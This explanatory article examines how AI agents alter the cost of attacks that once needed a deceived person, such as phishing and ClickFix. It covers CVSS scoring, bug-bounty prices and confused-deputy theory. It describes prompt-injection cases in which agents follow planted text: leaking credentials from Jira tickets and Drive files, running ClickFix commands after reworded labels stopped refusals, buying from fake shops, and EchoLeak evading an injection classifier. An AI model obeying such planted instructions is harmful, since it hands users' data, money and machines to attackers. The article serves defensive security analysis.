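# How AI agents change the cost of attacks that once relied on tricking a person

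## What did classic attacks need a person to do?

Many well-known attacks on computers work only if a person unwittingly helps by clicking a link, opening a file, pasting a command or installing a package. AI agents can now do all of these things for their users, often without asking first. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Agents make some attacks easier but not others, depending largely on what each attack originally needed from a person.

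A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of the flaw. Some exploits don't need anyone to be tricked, because the attacker can trigger the flaw by sending data to a server on the internet. In social engineering, the attacker deceives a person into doing something they are allowed to do, such as typing a password or running a program. Many attacks combine social engineering with an exploit, for instance when an email persuades someone to open a document that exploits a flaw in the word processor.

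The human step is the action that an attack needs from a deceived person. Security researchers call an attack zero-click if the victim doesn't have to do anything with the attacker's content, and one-click if a single action is enough. The human step limits how many victims an attacker gets, because most people who receive a lure ignore it. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker sends 10,000 emails, a filter stops 95% of them, and 2% of the people who receive the remaining 500 do what the attacker wants. The attacker gets ten victims. If the 2% drops to 1%, the attacker has to send twice as many emails for each victim. Much defensive practice aims to lower that percentage.

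### Six attacks and the step each one needs

In phishing, the attacker sends a message that seems to come from a bank, an employer or a delivery firm and links to a fake login page. The victim has to click the link and then type a password. The attacker usually gains something of value from the typed password, so a click alone may achieve little.

A malicious attachment is a file with harmful content that the victim has to open. Often the victim also has to take another step, such as allowing a document's macros (small programs inside it) to run.

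ClickFix is a newer technique in which a web page shows a fake error message or a fake captcha, the test by which websites check that a visitor is human, and tells the visitor to fix the problem by copying a command and running it on their own computer. Microsoft (2025) first saw it in emails sent between March and June 2024. One of these early campaigns sent tens of thousands of emails to organisations in the United States and Canada. The recipient had to open an attachment posing as an invoice or report, click a button in a fake Microsoft Word error, open a command window, and paste and run what the page had placed on the clipboard. The method spread even though it required so many steps from the victim. By August 2025 Microsoft was seeing ClickFix campaigns target thousands of devices every day, most often to install software that steals information. According to the Center for Internet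 Security's *ClickFix*, the technique accounted for over a third of all non-malware alerts in the first half of 2025 on the network monitoring service that this US non-profit runs. Microsoft (2026) described a later campaign that targeted Mac users in the same way.

The long human step in ClickFix helps the attacker by making the attack look like legitimate use. Microsoft explains that the attack can get past automated security tools because the victim launches the command. Those tools are better at detecting a suspicious file than at determining why a user started a program that came with the computer.

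Cross-site scripting attacks a website's visitors through a flaw in the site. The site fails to neutralise text that outsiders supply, such as a comment or a search term, so visitors' browsers run the attacker's text as code. That code gets the same access as the site's own code, which may include access to the visitor's account. The victim only has to view the page if the site stores the attacker's text, but has to follow a link if the text is carried in the link.

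Cross-site request forgery needs a person to visit an attacker's page while logged in to another site. After a person logs in to a site, the browser attaches a cookie to later requests to that site as proof of the login. Traditionally, it did so even when a different site had triggered the request. An attacker's page could therefore change the delivery address on a visitor's online shop account without the visitor noticing. Many websites now block the attack with secret tokens in their forms, and browsers limit when they send cookies. Unlike with phishing, neither protection depends on what the visitor notices.

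A malicious package is harmful code that an attacker publishes in a public collection of ready-made components that programmers download. The attacker may give it a name close to that of a popular package, or take over a package that people already trust. A developer then has to install it. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* that organisations can become exposed when they build such components into their systems. Even before AI agents, this attack could require little from a person, because tools that fetch updates automatically were already installing code that no one had looked at.

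### Why defenders came to rely on the step

No security team can repair every flaw or stop every bad message, so the point where a person must act is a natural place for a defence. Spam filters reduce how often people reach that point. Microsoft screens an average of 5.2 billion emails a day for malware and phishing (Microsoft, 2026). Because filtering is rarely certain, doubtful mail tends to go to a junk folder, where the recipient has to look for it. Browsers and operating systems warn users before opening a risky page or starting an unknown program. Employers teach staff to hover over a link and read the address before clicking. File-origin checks tag files from the internet so that the computer can show a warning or open them in a restricted mode until the user decides otherwise.

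Each of these controls leaves the final decision to a person, and much of its value depends on that person sometimes choosing not to go ahead. The short list of recommended measures that accompanies Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) includes training, along with software updates and multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond the password.

Attackers take trouble to avoid raising suspicion, which is some indirect evidence that hesitation loses them victims. Early ClickFix pages directed people to a command window that displays a warning when someone pastes several lines at once. Microsoft thinks these warnings might have put off potential victims, and the attackers began sending people to a different part of Windows. In a June 2025 campaign that impersonated the US Social Security Administration, the attackers hid their link's true destination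 behind an advertising redirect, so that a recipient who had learned to hover over links would see nothing alarming. Neither case measures how many people a warning or a training course protects.

In a ClickFix attack, the victim pastes a line of text instead of opening a downloaded file, so a check on the origin of files may have nothing to examine.

### How many breaches involve a human action

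The best-known figures come from Verizon, the US telecommunications company, which each year pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, meaning incidents in which data verifiably reached someone unauthorised. A "human element" was present in 62% of them, up from 60% the year before.

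The human element covers much more than breaches in which somebody fell for a trick. DomainTools reproduces its components from the 2025 edition: credential abuse at 32%, social actions such as phishing at 23%, errors at 14% and interaction with malware at 7%, with some overlap. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password may need no new action from anyone, although an earlier phishing email may well have supplied the password. An employee who sends a file to the wrong address has made a mistake without any attacker's prompting.

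Narrower figures are more useful for measuring the human step. In the 2026 edition, social engineering was the main pattern in 16% of breaches. Attackers first got in through phishing in 16% of breaches and through pretexting in 6%. In pretexting, the attacker uses an invented story to build trust, often by phone, before making the request they care about. So about a fifth of breaches start with deceiving a person, well below three-fifths.

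Exploiting vulnerabilities was the most common way in, accounting for 31% of breaches with a known entry route in Verizon's count, which excludes errors and insider misuse. Credential abuse fell to 13% while phishing held steady, so the data only partly support Verizon's account of a shift from tricking people to exploiting systems. The figures still show that a large share of attackers never needed a person to click anything, so an agent that clicks changes little for them.

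European data suggest that attackers who rely on people have been changing how they reach them. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, which covers attacks on EU institutions, reports that targeted email phishing fell from 41% to 31% of attempts to get in, while voice phishing and ClickFix grew. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), also noted more ClickFix and more phishing by text message during 2025.

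### What an AI agent does, and how text can misdirect it

An AI agent works in a loop. The language model receives a task from its user and produces a request for an action, such as opening a web page. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text or an image, and the model produces the next request. Depending on its tools, an agent can read mail, browse, click, fill in forms, run commands and install software. It can often act inside accounts where the user is already logged in, so its requests reach the website as part of the user's own session.

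Such software is now common at work. In a summary of its annual threat report, Microsoft (2026) says that 88% of enterprises are experimenting with agents. It also found that more than 40% of the organisations in its data make daily use of AI browsers, which have an assistant or agent built in.

The loop has a weakness because the user's instructions and the content of a web page reach the model through the same channel, and nothing in that channel reliably marks which is which. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. The security company Guardio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *"PromptFix" Attacks Could Supercharge Agentic AI Threats*, attributes this to "the model's inability to fully distinguish between instructions and regular content". Cross-site scripting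 is similar in that a machine acts on an outsider's text. A website can solve that problem by converting a few special characters, because program code has a strict grammar, but everyday language has no comparable set of characters to convert.

Researchers measure how well such attacks work by the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Developers commonly limit the damage with approval prompts and sandboxes. An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow the agent's next action before it runs. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach.

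### The confused deputy

A misdirected agent is dangerous mostly because of the access it already has, a problem computer scientists described long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, with special permission to write files in the system directory where it kept usage statistics. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. The customers' billing records were in the same directory, and one user gave the compiler the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let the debugging output overwrite the bills.

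That user did not have permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it wrote to the file on the user's behalf. A confused deputy is a program led in this way to use its own legitimate access for someone who lacks it.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in the system directory, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to update the list whenever a new one appeared. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to specify which it was using for a given request. Tymshare's programmers added a way to switch between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are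 tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to use it. Users would then give the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name, and could not give it a token for the billing file unless they already had one.

Cross-site request forgery fits the description well, with the browser as the deputy and the login cookie as the access. So does an agent that reads a stranger's email and then acts through its user's accounts. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) warns that AI agents will multiply such deputies and proposes capabilities as the remedy. A person who falls for a phishing email also lends an attacker their access, but they had a chance to become suspicious, which the compiler in Hardy's story did not.

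### How the public record describes a flaw

A vulnerability found in a product normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public entry that identifies and describes it. Phishing as such has no CVE record because there is no product to repair, though a cross-site scripting flaw in a particular program can have one. Nearly 40,000 CVE records appeared in the first half of 2026, according to Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026).

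Organisations don't fix all of these flaws promptly. Even among flaws that the US government lists as already under attack, Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% in 2025. Security teams have to choose which to fix first, and many sort by severity. The usual measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10.

The score depends partly on the User Interaction metric. According to *User Interaction*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, this metric records whether anyone other than the attacker must take part. Its newer version also grades how deliberate that participation has to be. The score is highest when the attack needs nobody else. If two flaws are otherwise alike, the one that works only after a victim opens a file is therefore rated less severe, and may go unfixed for longer.

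## What happens to the human step when an agent does the work?

When an agent takes over a task, an attack step that once needed a person can change in one of three ways. It disappears if the agent reads the attacker's content without anyone having opened it. It passes to the agent if the attack still needs a click or a pasted command, and the attacker then has to trick the agent into supplying it. It moves earlier if the user's only contribution was to give the agent access to a mailbox or a command line, perhaps months before. Different steps of the same attack often change in different ways.

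### Gone, passed on or moved earlier

The human step disappears most completely when an agent reads material that strangers can add to. In August 2025 the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on several widely used business AI products. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes one against Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, that worked when a developer had connected it to Jira, where teams track tasks and bugs. A planted Jira ticket could make Cursor run code and leak credentials from the developer's files without the developer doing anything.

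Another demonstration used a document that the attacker shared into the victim's Google Drive. The victim didn't have to open it, only to ask ChatGPT to summarise a recent meeting. ChatGPT then came across the document, searched for the keys that programs use to access online services, and sent them to an outside server. The attack counts as zero-click because the victim's request for a summary was not an action aimed at the attacker's content.

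That attack also depended on a human step, but it came earlier, when the victim linked ChatGPT to Google Drive. Unlike someone clicking a phishing link, the user is approving a well-known product, and the attacker's document may not exist yet, so even a careful user has nothing suspicious to notice. The access the user agreed to still limits the damage. *Local AI Agent*, from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, warns that an attacker who takes control of an agent on someone's computer effectively gains all of the agent's access.

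When an agent takes over a step, the attacker still has to deceive either a person or the agent. In Guardio's *Scamlexity*, researchers told Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy a watch from a fake shop. In some runs Comet completed the purchase, using an address and card details that the user had saved in the browser. In others it refused or left the payment to the user. When Comet completed the purchase, it made the checkout decision that a wary shopper would otherwise have faced, and the user had in effect decided to hand over the card details earlier, when saving them.

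### ClickFix with an agent as the victim

ClickFix requires a person to carry out many steps, so it is a good test of how many an agent will take over. On 15 May 2025, at a workshop in San Francisco, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed the attack working on a computer-use agent, which operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. His write-up, *AI ClickFix*, on the blog Embrace The Red, describes both versions of the attack.

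| Stage | A person | The agent in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving | Follows a link or visits a website that attackers have altered | Opens a page that Rehberger built |
| Accepting the pretext | Sees a fake error or a fake check for human visitors | Reads a similar fake check |
| First click | Clicks a button that copies a command to the clipboard | Clicks a button with the same effect |
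| Opening a command window | Follows instructions to open one | Finds the program on the screen and opens it |
| Running the command | Pastes it and presses Enter | Does the same |

The attack no longer needed a person to click, paste or run anything. It still needed an agent that reached the page and had a command window available, which Rehberger had installed on the test computer. He tried several variants, and nearly all of them worked. The model occasionally refused, but almost never after he reworded two labels on the page. He doesn't say how many attempts he made, so the success rate is unknown. The model is also several generations old now.

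Opening a command window is probably the oddest of these requests for a person, since many people never use one. It is an ordinary action for a computer-use agent, so a step that would have stopped some people may not slow the agent down. To defend against the human version, Microsoft recommends teaching staff to recognise the lures and blocking the part of Windows where victims paste the command. An employer can't retrain a vendor's model as it would its staff, but it can deny the agent access to a command line.

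MITRE now catalogues this kind of deception separately as *AI Agent Clickbait*, which covers web pages designed to bait agents into clicking buttons or copying code. The attacker's gain depends on where the agent runs. Guardio told The Hacker News (2025) that a version of ClickFix it built for agents got both Comet and ChatGPT's agent mode to click. With ChatGPT, the downloaded file landed in a sandbox, not on the user's computer.

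### When a missing step makes an attack cheaper

An attack with several necessary steps succeeds only if all of them do. Its chance of success is therefore the product of the chances of its steps, where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have worked:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* to estimate how much AI helps attackers. The rule works equally well when the victim is the one using AI.

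Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 emails that try to get a person to run a command (all numbers here are invented). Filters let through 90% of the emails, or 9,000. Recipients open 30% of those, or 2,700. Of the people who open the email, 5%, or 135, click the link, and 20% of those, or 27, run the command. The overall success rate is 0.27% of emails sent.

Now suppose every recipient has an agent that handles their mail and can run commands. Again 90% of the emails arrive, and the agents read 60% of those, or 5,400. Let q be the compliance rate, the share of agents that do what the email says after reading it. The attack then succeeds for 0.9 × 0.6 × q of the emails sent. This equals the human route's success rate of 0.27% when q is 0.0027 ÷ 0.54, or 0.5%.

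If sending the 10,000 emails costs $270, the cost of each success is as follows.

| Route | Successes per 10,000 emails | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 27 | $10 |
| Agent, q = 0.1% | about 5 | $50 |
| Agent, q = 0.5% | 27 | $10 |
| Agent, q = 5% | 270 | $1 |

The agent route has fewer steps in every row, but it is cheaper for the attacker only when q is above 0.5%. An agent that reads everything and almost never follows a stranger's instructions would make this attack more expensive.

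The break-even point also depends on how many people click and how many have a suitable agent. If training cut the share who click from 5% to 1%, the human route would yield only about 5 successes, and the agent route would match it at a q of just 0.1%. An organisation whose staff are good at spotting lures therefore needs a more resistant agent to avoid becoming an easier target. If 5% still clicked but only one in ten recipients had a suitable agent, q would have to reach 5%.

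Agents may also be less likely than people to encounter a lure. In August 2026, Microsoft described a ClickFix campaign that shows its page mainly to visitors who appear to be using a genuine browser on a Mac, which hides it from many automated scanners. An agent that browses from a vendor's server might never encounter the page.

An agent can add to an organisation's risk even when q is below the break-even point. If people still read their own mail, attackers can reach them as before. At a q of 0.1%, separate mailings to people and agents would together produce about 32 successes, compared with 27 from the mailing to people alone. The agent mailing would be a poor investment for the attacker, but the organisation would still have five more incidents to deal with.

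Murray and colleagues also simplify real attacks by treating each step as either a success or a failure, although an attacker may get half of the files they wanted. They estimate the damage from a successful attack separately from its probability, which is useful here because a sandbox may greatly reduce the damage from each success without changing q.

### Many copies of one model

The product gives the average number of victims, but not how much that number varies. For people, the variation is usually modest because the 2,700 who open the email have different jobs and levels of suspicion, and mostly decide separately. Agents that run on the same model are much more alike.

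If 5,400 agents read the email and q is 0.5%, the attacker would get 27 victims on average, whether the agents respond independently of one another or all respond identically. If they respond independently, about 95% of such mailings would produce between 17 and 37 victims. If they all respond identically, there is a 0.5% chance of 5,400 victims and a 99.5% chance of none. An organisation that can recover from 27 compromised accounts may not be able to recover from 5,400.

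Real agents fall somewhere in between. Their models' outputs vary from run to run, as Guardio saw with the fake shop, and their users give them different instructions and tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how alike the responses are. The researchers ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, then repeated 2,679 of the successful attacks. Attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model at least half the time when repeated. Yet only 0.5% of all attempts against one of those models, Claude Opus 4.5, had succeeded during the competition.

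The average success rate can therefore be low even when a few attacks work more often than not. Attackers don't have to send the attacks that fail, so the relevant q is the success rate of the particular attack they send. Participants in the competition had an easier task than attackers usually do, though, because they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

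Some attacks also carried over from one model to another. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Part of the overlap may come from participants reusing ideas that had worked for them elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also suggests that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. Using several vendors may therefore protect a company less than it expects.

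Insurers worry about the same problem. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from the insurance broker Aon that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but can't easily price a failure at an AI provider that hits many customers together. A fault in a widely used model has no obvious scale of severity, unlike a hurricane, which also causes many losses at once but is an outside event whose strength insurers can measure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that a bug or a bad setting in a popular application, rather than in the model, could also hit all of the application's customers at once.

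Attackers can test a lure on an agent in private, by opening an account with the same product or by downloading the model if its developer has released it. They can only test a lure on people by sending it to someone, who may report it. In Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering*, researchers tested a fake shop page against Comet and, in under four minutes, had a version that it accepted.

Rehearsal adds a fixed cost, which the attacker can spread over many victims. In the invented example, suppose that $2,430 of testing raises q to 5%. The first mailing then costs $2,700 and brings 270 successes, at $10 each, the same as the human route. After ten such mailings, the average cost per success falls to $1.90. Some of this gain would be lost because the attacker can't see what instructions each agent has or which accounts it can reach, so the rehearsal copy won't match every victim's agent.

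The vendor can also fix every copy of an agent at once. In another of Zenity's demonstrations, planted customer records led Einstein, an AI assistant from the software company Salesforce, to replace customers' email addresses with ones the attacker controlled. Salesforce said that it had fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025, about a month before Zenity presented the attack publicly. An employer cannot make all of its staff immune to a trick overnight. Ordinary software flaws often last longer too, because each organisation has to install the fix.

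Money spent on rehearsing an attack can be wasted if the vendor fixes the problem quickly. If the vendor in the example blocks the attack after the first mailing, the attacker has paid as much per victim as it would have cost to trick a person. But the vendor first has to find out about the attack. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it, and Dziemian and colleagues still recorded 8,648 successes. A user who sees a normal reply has no reason to report anything. A repair may also block one version of an attack without removing the underlying weakness, since no vendor has found a general fix for prompt injection.

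### What a click is worth to people who buy exploits

Bug bounties, in which companies pay researchers for reporting flaws, provide outside evidence of the value of a human step. Several programmes pay different amounts for exploits that need a click and exploits that don't, much as CVSS gives them different severity scores. Apple announced in October 2025 that it would raise both amounts. Google has a similar scale for its mobile apps, and Meta's *Mobile remote code execution* states the discount as a multiplier based on the number of clicks. Hacking contests make the same distinction. For example, SecurityWeek's *$1 Million Offered for WhatsApp Exploit at Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* lists two prizes for running code on a victim's phone through WhatsApp.

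| Buyer and target | Top price, no action by the victim | Top price, one action | Discount for needing the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, chain of exploits, before November 2025 | $1 million | $250,000 | 75% |
| Apple, chain of exploits, from November 2025 | $2 million | $1 million | 50% |
| Google, running code through a top-tier app | $300,000 | $150,000 | 50% |
| Meta, running code through one of its main apps | $300,000 | $225,000 | 25% |
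| SecurityWeek, WhatsApp prizes at Pwn2Own | $1 million | $500,000 | 50% |

Private-market prices show a similar pattern, though the comparison is less clean. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, buys exploits and sells them to institutional clients. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* reports that Crowdfense offers $5 million to $7 million for a zero-click attack on iPhones through iMessage, and $2 million to $3 million for a one-click attack through the Chrome browser. The two attacks exploit different software, so the need for a click explains only part of the price gap.

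These discounts are much smaller than the invented example would suggest. If Apple paid in proportion to the expected number of victims, a 50% discount would mean that half of all targets click, ten times the 5% in the example. But Apple sets its top prices with mercenary spyware in mind, which costs millions of dollars to develop and which its operators use against very few people. An attacker with a single target can research that person and tailor a lure to them, so the chance of a click is probably far higher than in a mass mailing. Bounties also reflect which attacks a company most wants to hear about. Apple quadrupled its one-click price while only doubling its zero-click price, and it is very unlikely that a change in how often iPhone owners click explains the difference.

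The discount is much larger when the victim has to do more than click. Google pays at most $15,000, a 95% discount, if the victim must install a malicious app or has changed the vulnerable app's default settings. Apple pays $100,000 for completely bypassing Gatekeeper, the Mac feature that checks downloaded programs, if the victim only has to open the program normally. It pays at most $10,000 if the victim also has to do something like drag the program into the Applications folder. An agent that installs software for its user may therefore remove a much bigger obstacle than one that only follows links, if the attacker can get it to comply.

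A traditional exploit that these programmes buy is most valuable when it works nearly every time, whereas an agent may not comply every time. OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty that covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks one of its agents, but the attack must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This threshold makes reports easier to verify, but it is a hundred times the break-even rate in the invented example. In that example, an attack that worked 5% of the time would fall below the threshold even though it would produce ten times as many victims as the human route.

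## How do vulnerability records score a click made by an agent?

Vulnerability records use the User Interaction metric in CVSS to score whether an attack depends on a person's action. The metric's standard examples are a person opening a file, visiting a page or accepting a warning. When an agent does these things, scorers have to decide whether that counts as user interaction, and they have treated similar cases differently.

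### A human user or a user-initiated process

FIRST, the US non-profit that maintains CVSS, defines the User Interaction metric in two sentences that conflict on whether the participant must be human. In the first, the metric captures the need for "a human user, other than the attacker" to take part. In the second, it determines whether the attacker can act alone or whether "a separate user (or user-initiated process) must participate in some manner". Both sentences appear in the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* and in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023).

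An agent that handles someone's mail might open an attacker's message and follow the link in it. No human took part, so the opening sentence suggests that the attack needs no interaction. But the user started the agent, so it is a user-initiated process, and the next sentence suggests that the attack does need interaction. The case is even harder if the agent runs automatically whenever mail arrives. The user set it up, perhaps months ago, but an administrator also set up the mail server, and nobody would count the server's handling of a message as user interaction.

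The two versions differ mainly in the values a scorer can choose. Version 3.1 has None, for flaws that attackers can exploit "without interaction from any user", and Required for the rest. Version 4 adds the word "human" to the definition of None. FIRST had already used that word in the opening sentence of version 3.1, although CERT/CC summarises the older metric as being about "a user". Version 4 also splits Required into Passive and Active. Passive means limited, involuntary interaction, such as viewing a web page that an attacker has altered. Active means specific, conscious actions, such as importing a file in a particular way or dismissing a security warning.

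The added word "human" strengthens the case for scoring an agent's click as None. But the new grades are hard to apply to agents because they depend on what the user is aware of. An agent that dismisses a security warning does something FIRST lists as an example of Active, while its user may not be aware of anything. A scorer could defend None because no human acted, Passive because the user started the agent without knowing about the attack, or Active because the attack required dismissing a warning.

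Under another of FIRST's rules, if an attack works only in a particular configuration, the scorer should assume the product is in that configuration. An agent that can either ask for approval or act without it should therefore be scored as acting without it if the attack needs that setting. The rule doesn't settle whether starting the agent counts as interaction.

### EchoLeak, worked through the formula

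The best-known test of the metric is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212* (2025), researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft published the record, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how a single email let an outsider without an account extract a company's internal data. The attack got past several defences, including Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions. The data left through an image that loaded automatically, so the attacker didn't need an employee to open the email, believe it, follow a link or send anything back.

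The user still had to ask Copilot a routine question, according to social media posts collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The email sat unread until then, when Copilot retrieved it as background material. Like the ChatGPT attack through Google Drive, this still counts as zero-click in the usual sense, but how CVSS should score it is less clear. Under version 3.1, User Interaction is Required if a user has to "take some action before the vulnerability can be exploited", and asking a question is an action. One of FIRST's version 4 examples of Passive interaction is running a program that calls on a malicious file planted earlier, which closely resembles asking Copilot a question after an attacker has planted an email.

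Microsoft nevertheless chose None. NIST, the US standards agency that maintains the National Vulnerability Database, also chose None, according to the copy of the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database.

In version 3.1, FIRST calculates how easy a flaw is to exploit as follows:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each metric value has a fixed constant. For user interaction it is 0.85 for None and 0.62 for Required. Microsoft rated EchoLeak as an attack over a network (0.85), of low complexity (0.77), that needs no privileges (0.85) and no interaction (0.85):

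8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

A separate part of the formula measures the damage. Microsoft recorded a high loss of confidentiality, a low loss of integrity and no loss of availability, which gives an impact of 4.72. It also judged that the attack could reach resources beyond the vulnerable component, so the formula multiplies the sum of the two parts by 1.08. That gives 1.08 × (3.89 + 4.72), or 9.29, which FIRST's rules round up to the next tenth, for a score of 9.3.

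If Microsoft had set User Interaction to Required, exploitability would have been 2.84 and the score 8.2, which would have moved EchoLeak from "critical", which starts at 9.0, to "high". Requiring user interaction lowers exploitability by 27% but doesn't change the impact part, so no version 3.1 score can fall by much more than one point.

Disagreement about the damage had a larger effect on EchoLeak's score. NIST judged that the flaw caused no loss of integrity and affected nothing beyond Copilot, and scored it 7.5, 1.8 points below Microsoft's score.

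### Six other flaws in AI products

Microsoft set user interaction to Required for a flaw in GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, in the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* explains that Copilot could change a project's files without the user's approval, so an attacker could plant instructions in source code and use them to run code on the developer's computer. CVE records don't include the reasons for each value, but Microsoft probably chose Required because a developer has to open the attacker's files and put Copilot to work on them, whereas an employee hit by EchoLeak never sees the email. Still, both attacks start with a user asking an assistant for ordinary help, and neither needs the user to approve the harmful action.

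The choice also affects the attack vector metric, which Microsoft rated as Local for the GitHub Copilot flaw. FIRST reserves that value for attackers who already have access to the computer, or who rely on another person to take an action such as opening a malicious document. If an agent reading a file doesn't count as a person acting, Local is hard to justify for an attacker without access, and the scorer would probably have to change it to Network. Changing both the attack vector and interaction values would raise the score from 7.8 to 9.8, while changing the interaction value alone would raise it only to 8.4.

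The tool mcp-remote connects AI applications to outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools and data. The CVE Program's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) describes how a malicious server could run commands on the computer that connected to it. The security company JFrog, which published the record, marked user interaction as Required, presumably because a person has to decide to connect. If an agent chose its own servers, the flaw would need no decision from a person, and the score would be 10.0 instead of 9.6.

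OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), it took a server address from a link and connected to it "without prompting", handing over a secret token that grants access. The record lists user interaction as Required. The lack of a prompt removed one possible human step, but the victim still had to visit the attacker's page.

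Two companies that rated the OpenClaw flaw under version 4 disagreed about how deliberate that visit was. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU123334 Information disclosure in OpenClaw* (2026) rates it Active, while Mend.io's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates it Passive. FIRST's examples support both ratings. They treat viewing an altered page as Passive, but sending a crafted string to a web application, as in cross-site scripting through a link, as Active. Since the two companies disagree about a person's click, they will probably also disagree about how to score a click made by an agent.

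Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, is the clearest case of an attack that needs no action from a user. The advisory in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), published on 24 April 2026, lists user interaction as None and has a score of 10.0. The flaw affected headless mode, in which the agent runs unattended, often in the automated systems that test new code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in this mode the agent automatically trusted the folder it was working in. An outsider could get their own content loaded as configuration and run commands before the agent's sandbox started. Google's fix requires somebody to review and set up that trust by hand, which restores a human decision, but well before any attack.

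Rating user interaction as "None" is easy to defend here, since nobody is present in headless mode and the scorer must assume that mode under FIRST's rule about configurations. The other metrics match mcp-remote's, so user interaction accounts for the whole gap between this score of 10.0 and mcp-remote's 9.6. Without the CVSS cap of 10, the gap would be 1.1 points.

Two records for Aider, an open-source programming agent, score user interaction differently for no obvious reason. The flaw in OSV's *CVE-2026-85674* (2026) let an attacker's project run commands without confirmation when a user started Aider inside it. Its user interaction value is Passive under version 4, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85674* (2026) names the security company VulnCheck as the record's assigner. The value for the flaw in OSV's *CVE-2026-10175* (2026) is None, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2335* (2026) supplies that flaw's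 version 3.1 score. Yet the person who reported the second flaw, in VulDB's *paul-gauthier aider 0.86.3 Code Injection*, describes a prompt injection in project files that Aider reads, so somebody normally has to run Aider on the attacker's project there too.

The last column of the table below changes only the user interaction value. The same calculation isn't possible for the Aider startup flaw because it was scored with version 4, which replaced the formula with a different method.

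| Flaw | What a person still has to do | User Interaction | Published score | Score with the other value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot a question | None | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| GitHub Copilot | Probably open a project and use Copilot on it | Required | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| mcp-remote | Connect to the attacker's server | Required | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| OpenClaw | Visit the attacker's page | Required | 8.8 | 9.8 |
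| Gemini CLI | Nothing, in headless mode | None | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Aider, startup commands | Start Aider in the attacker's project | Passive (version 4) | 8.5 | – |
| Aider, prompt injection | Run Aider on the attacker's project | None | 6.3 | 5.5 |

Scorers seem to agree that visiting an attacker's page counts as user interaction. They disagree about whether using an AI tool on material that turns out to be hostile also counts. Agents make this second case common, and it is the one described in the EchoLeak, GitHub Copilot and both Aider records.

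Only some of these attacks deceive a model. EchoLeak, the GitHub Copilot flaw and the second Aider flaw are prompt injections. The mcp-remote and OpenClaw records describe ordinary mistakes in the software around the model, and the Aider startup flaw works without the model doing anything. A count of CVE records for AI products would therefore be a poor measure of how often attackers deceive agents.

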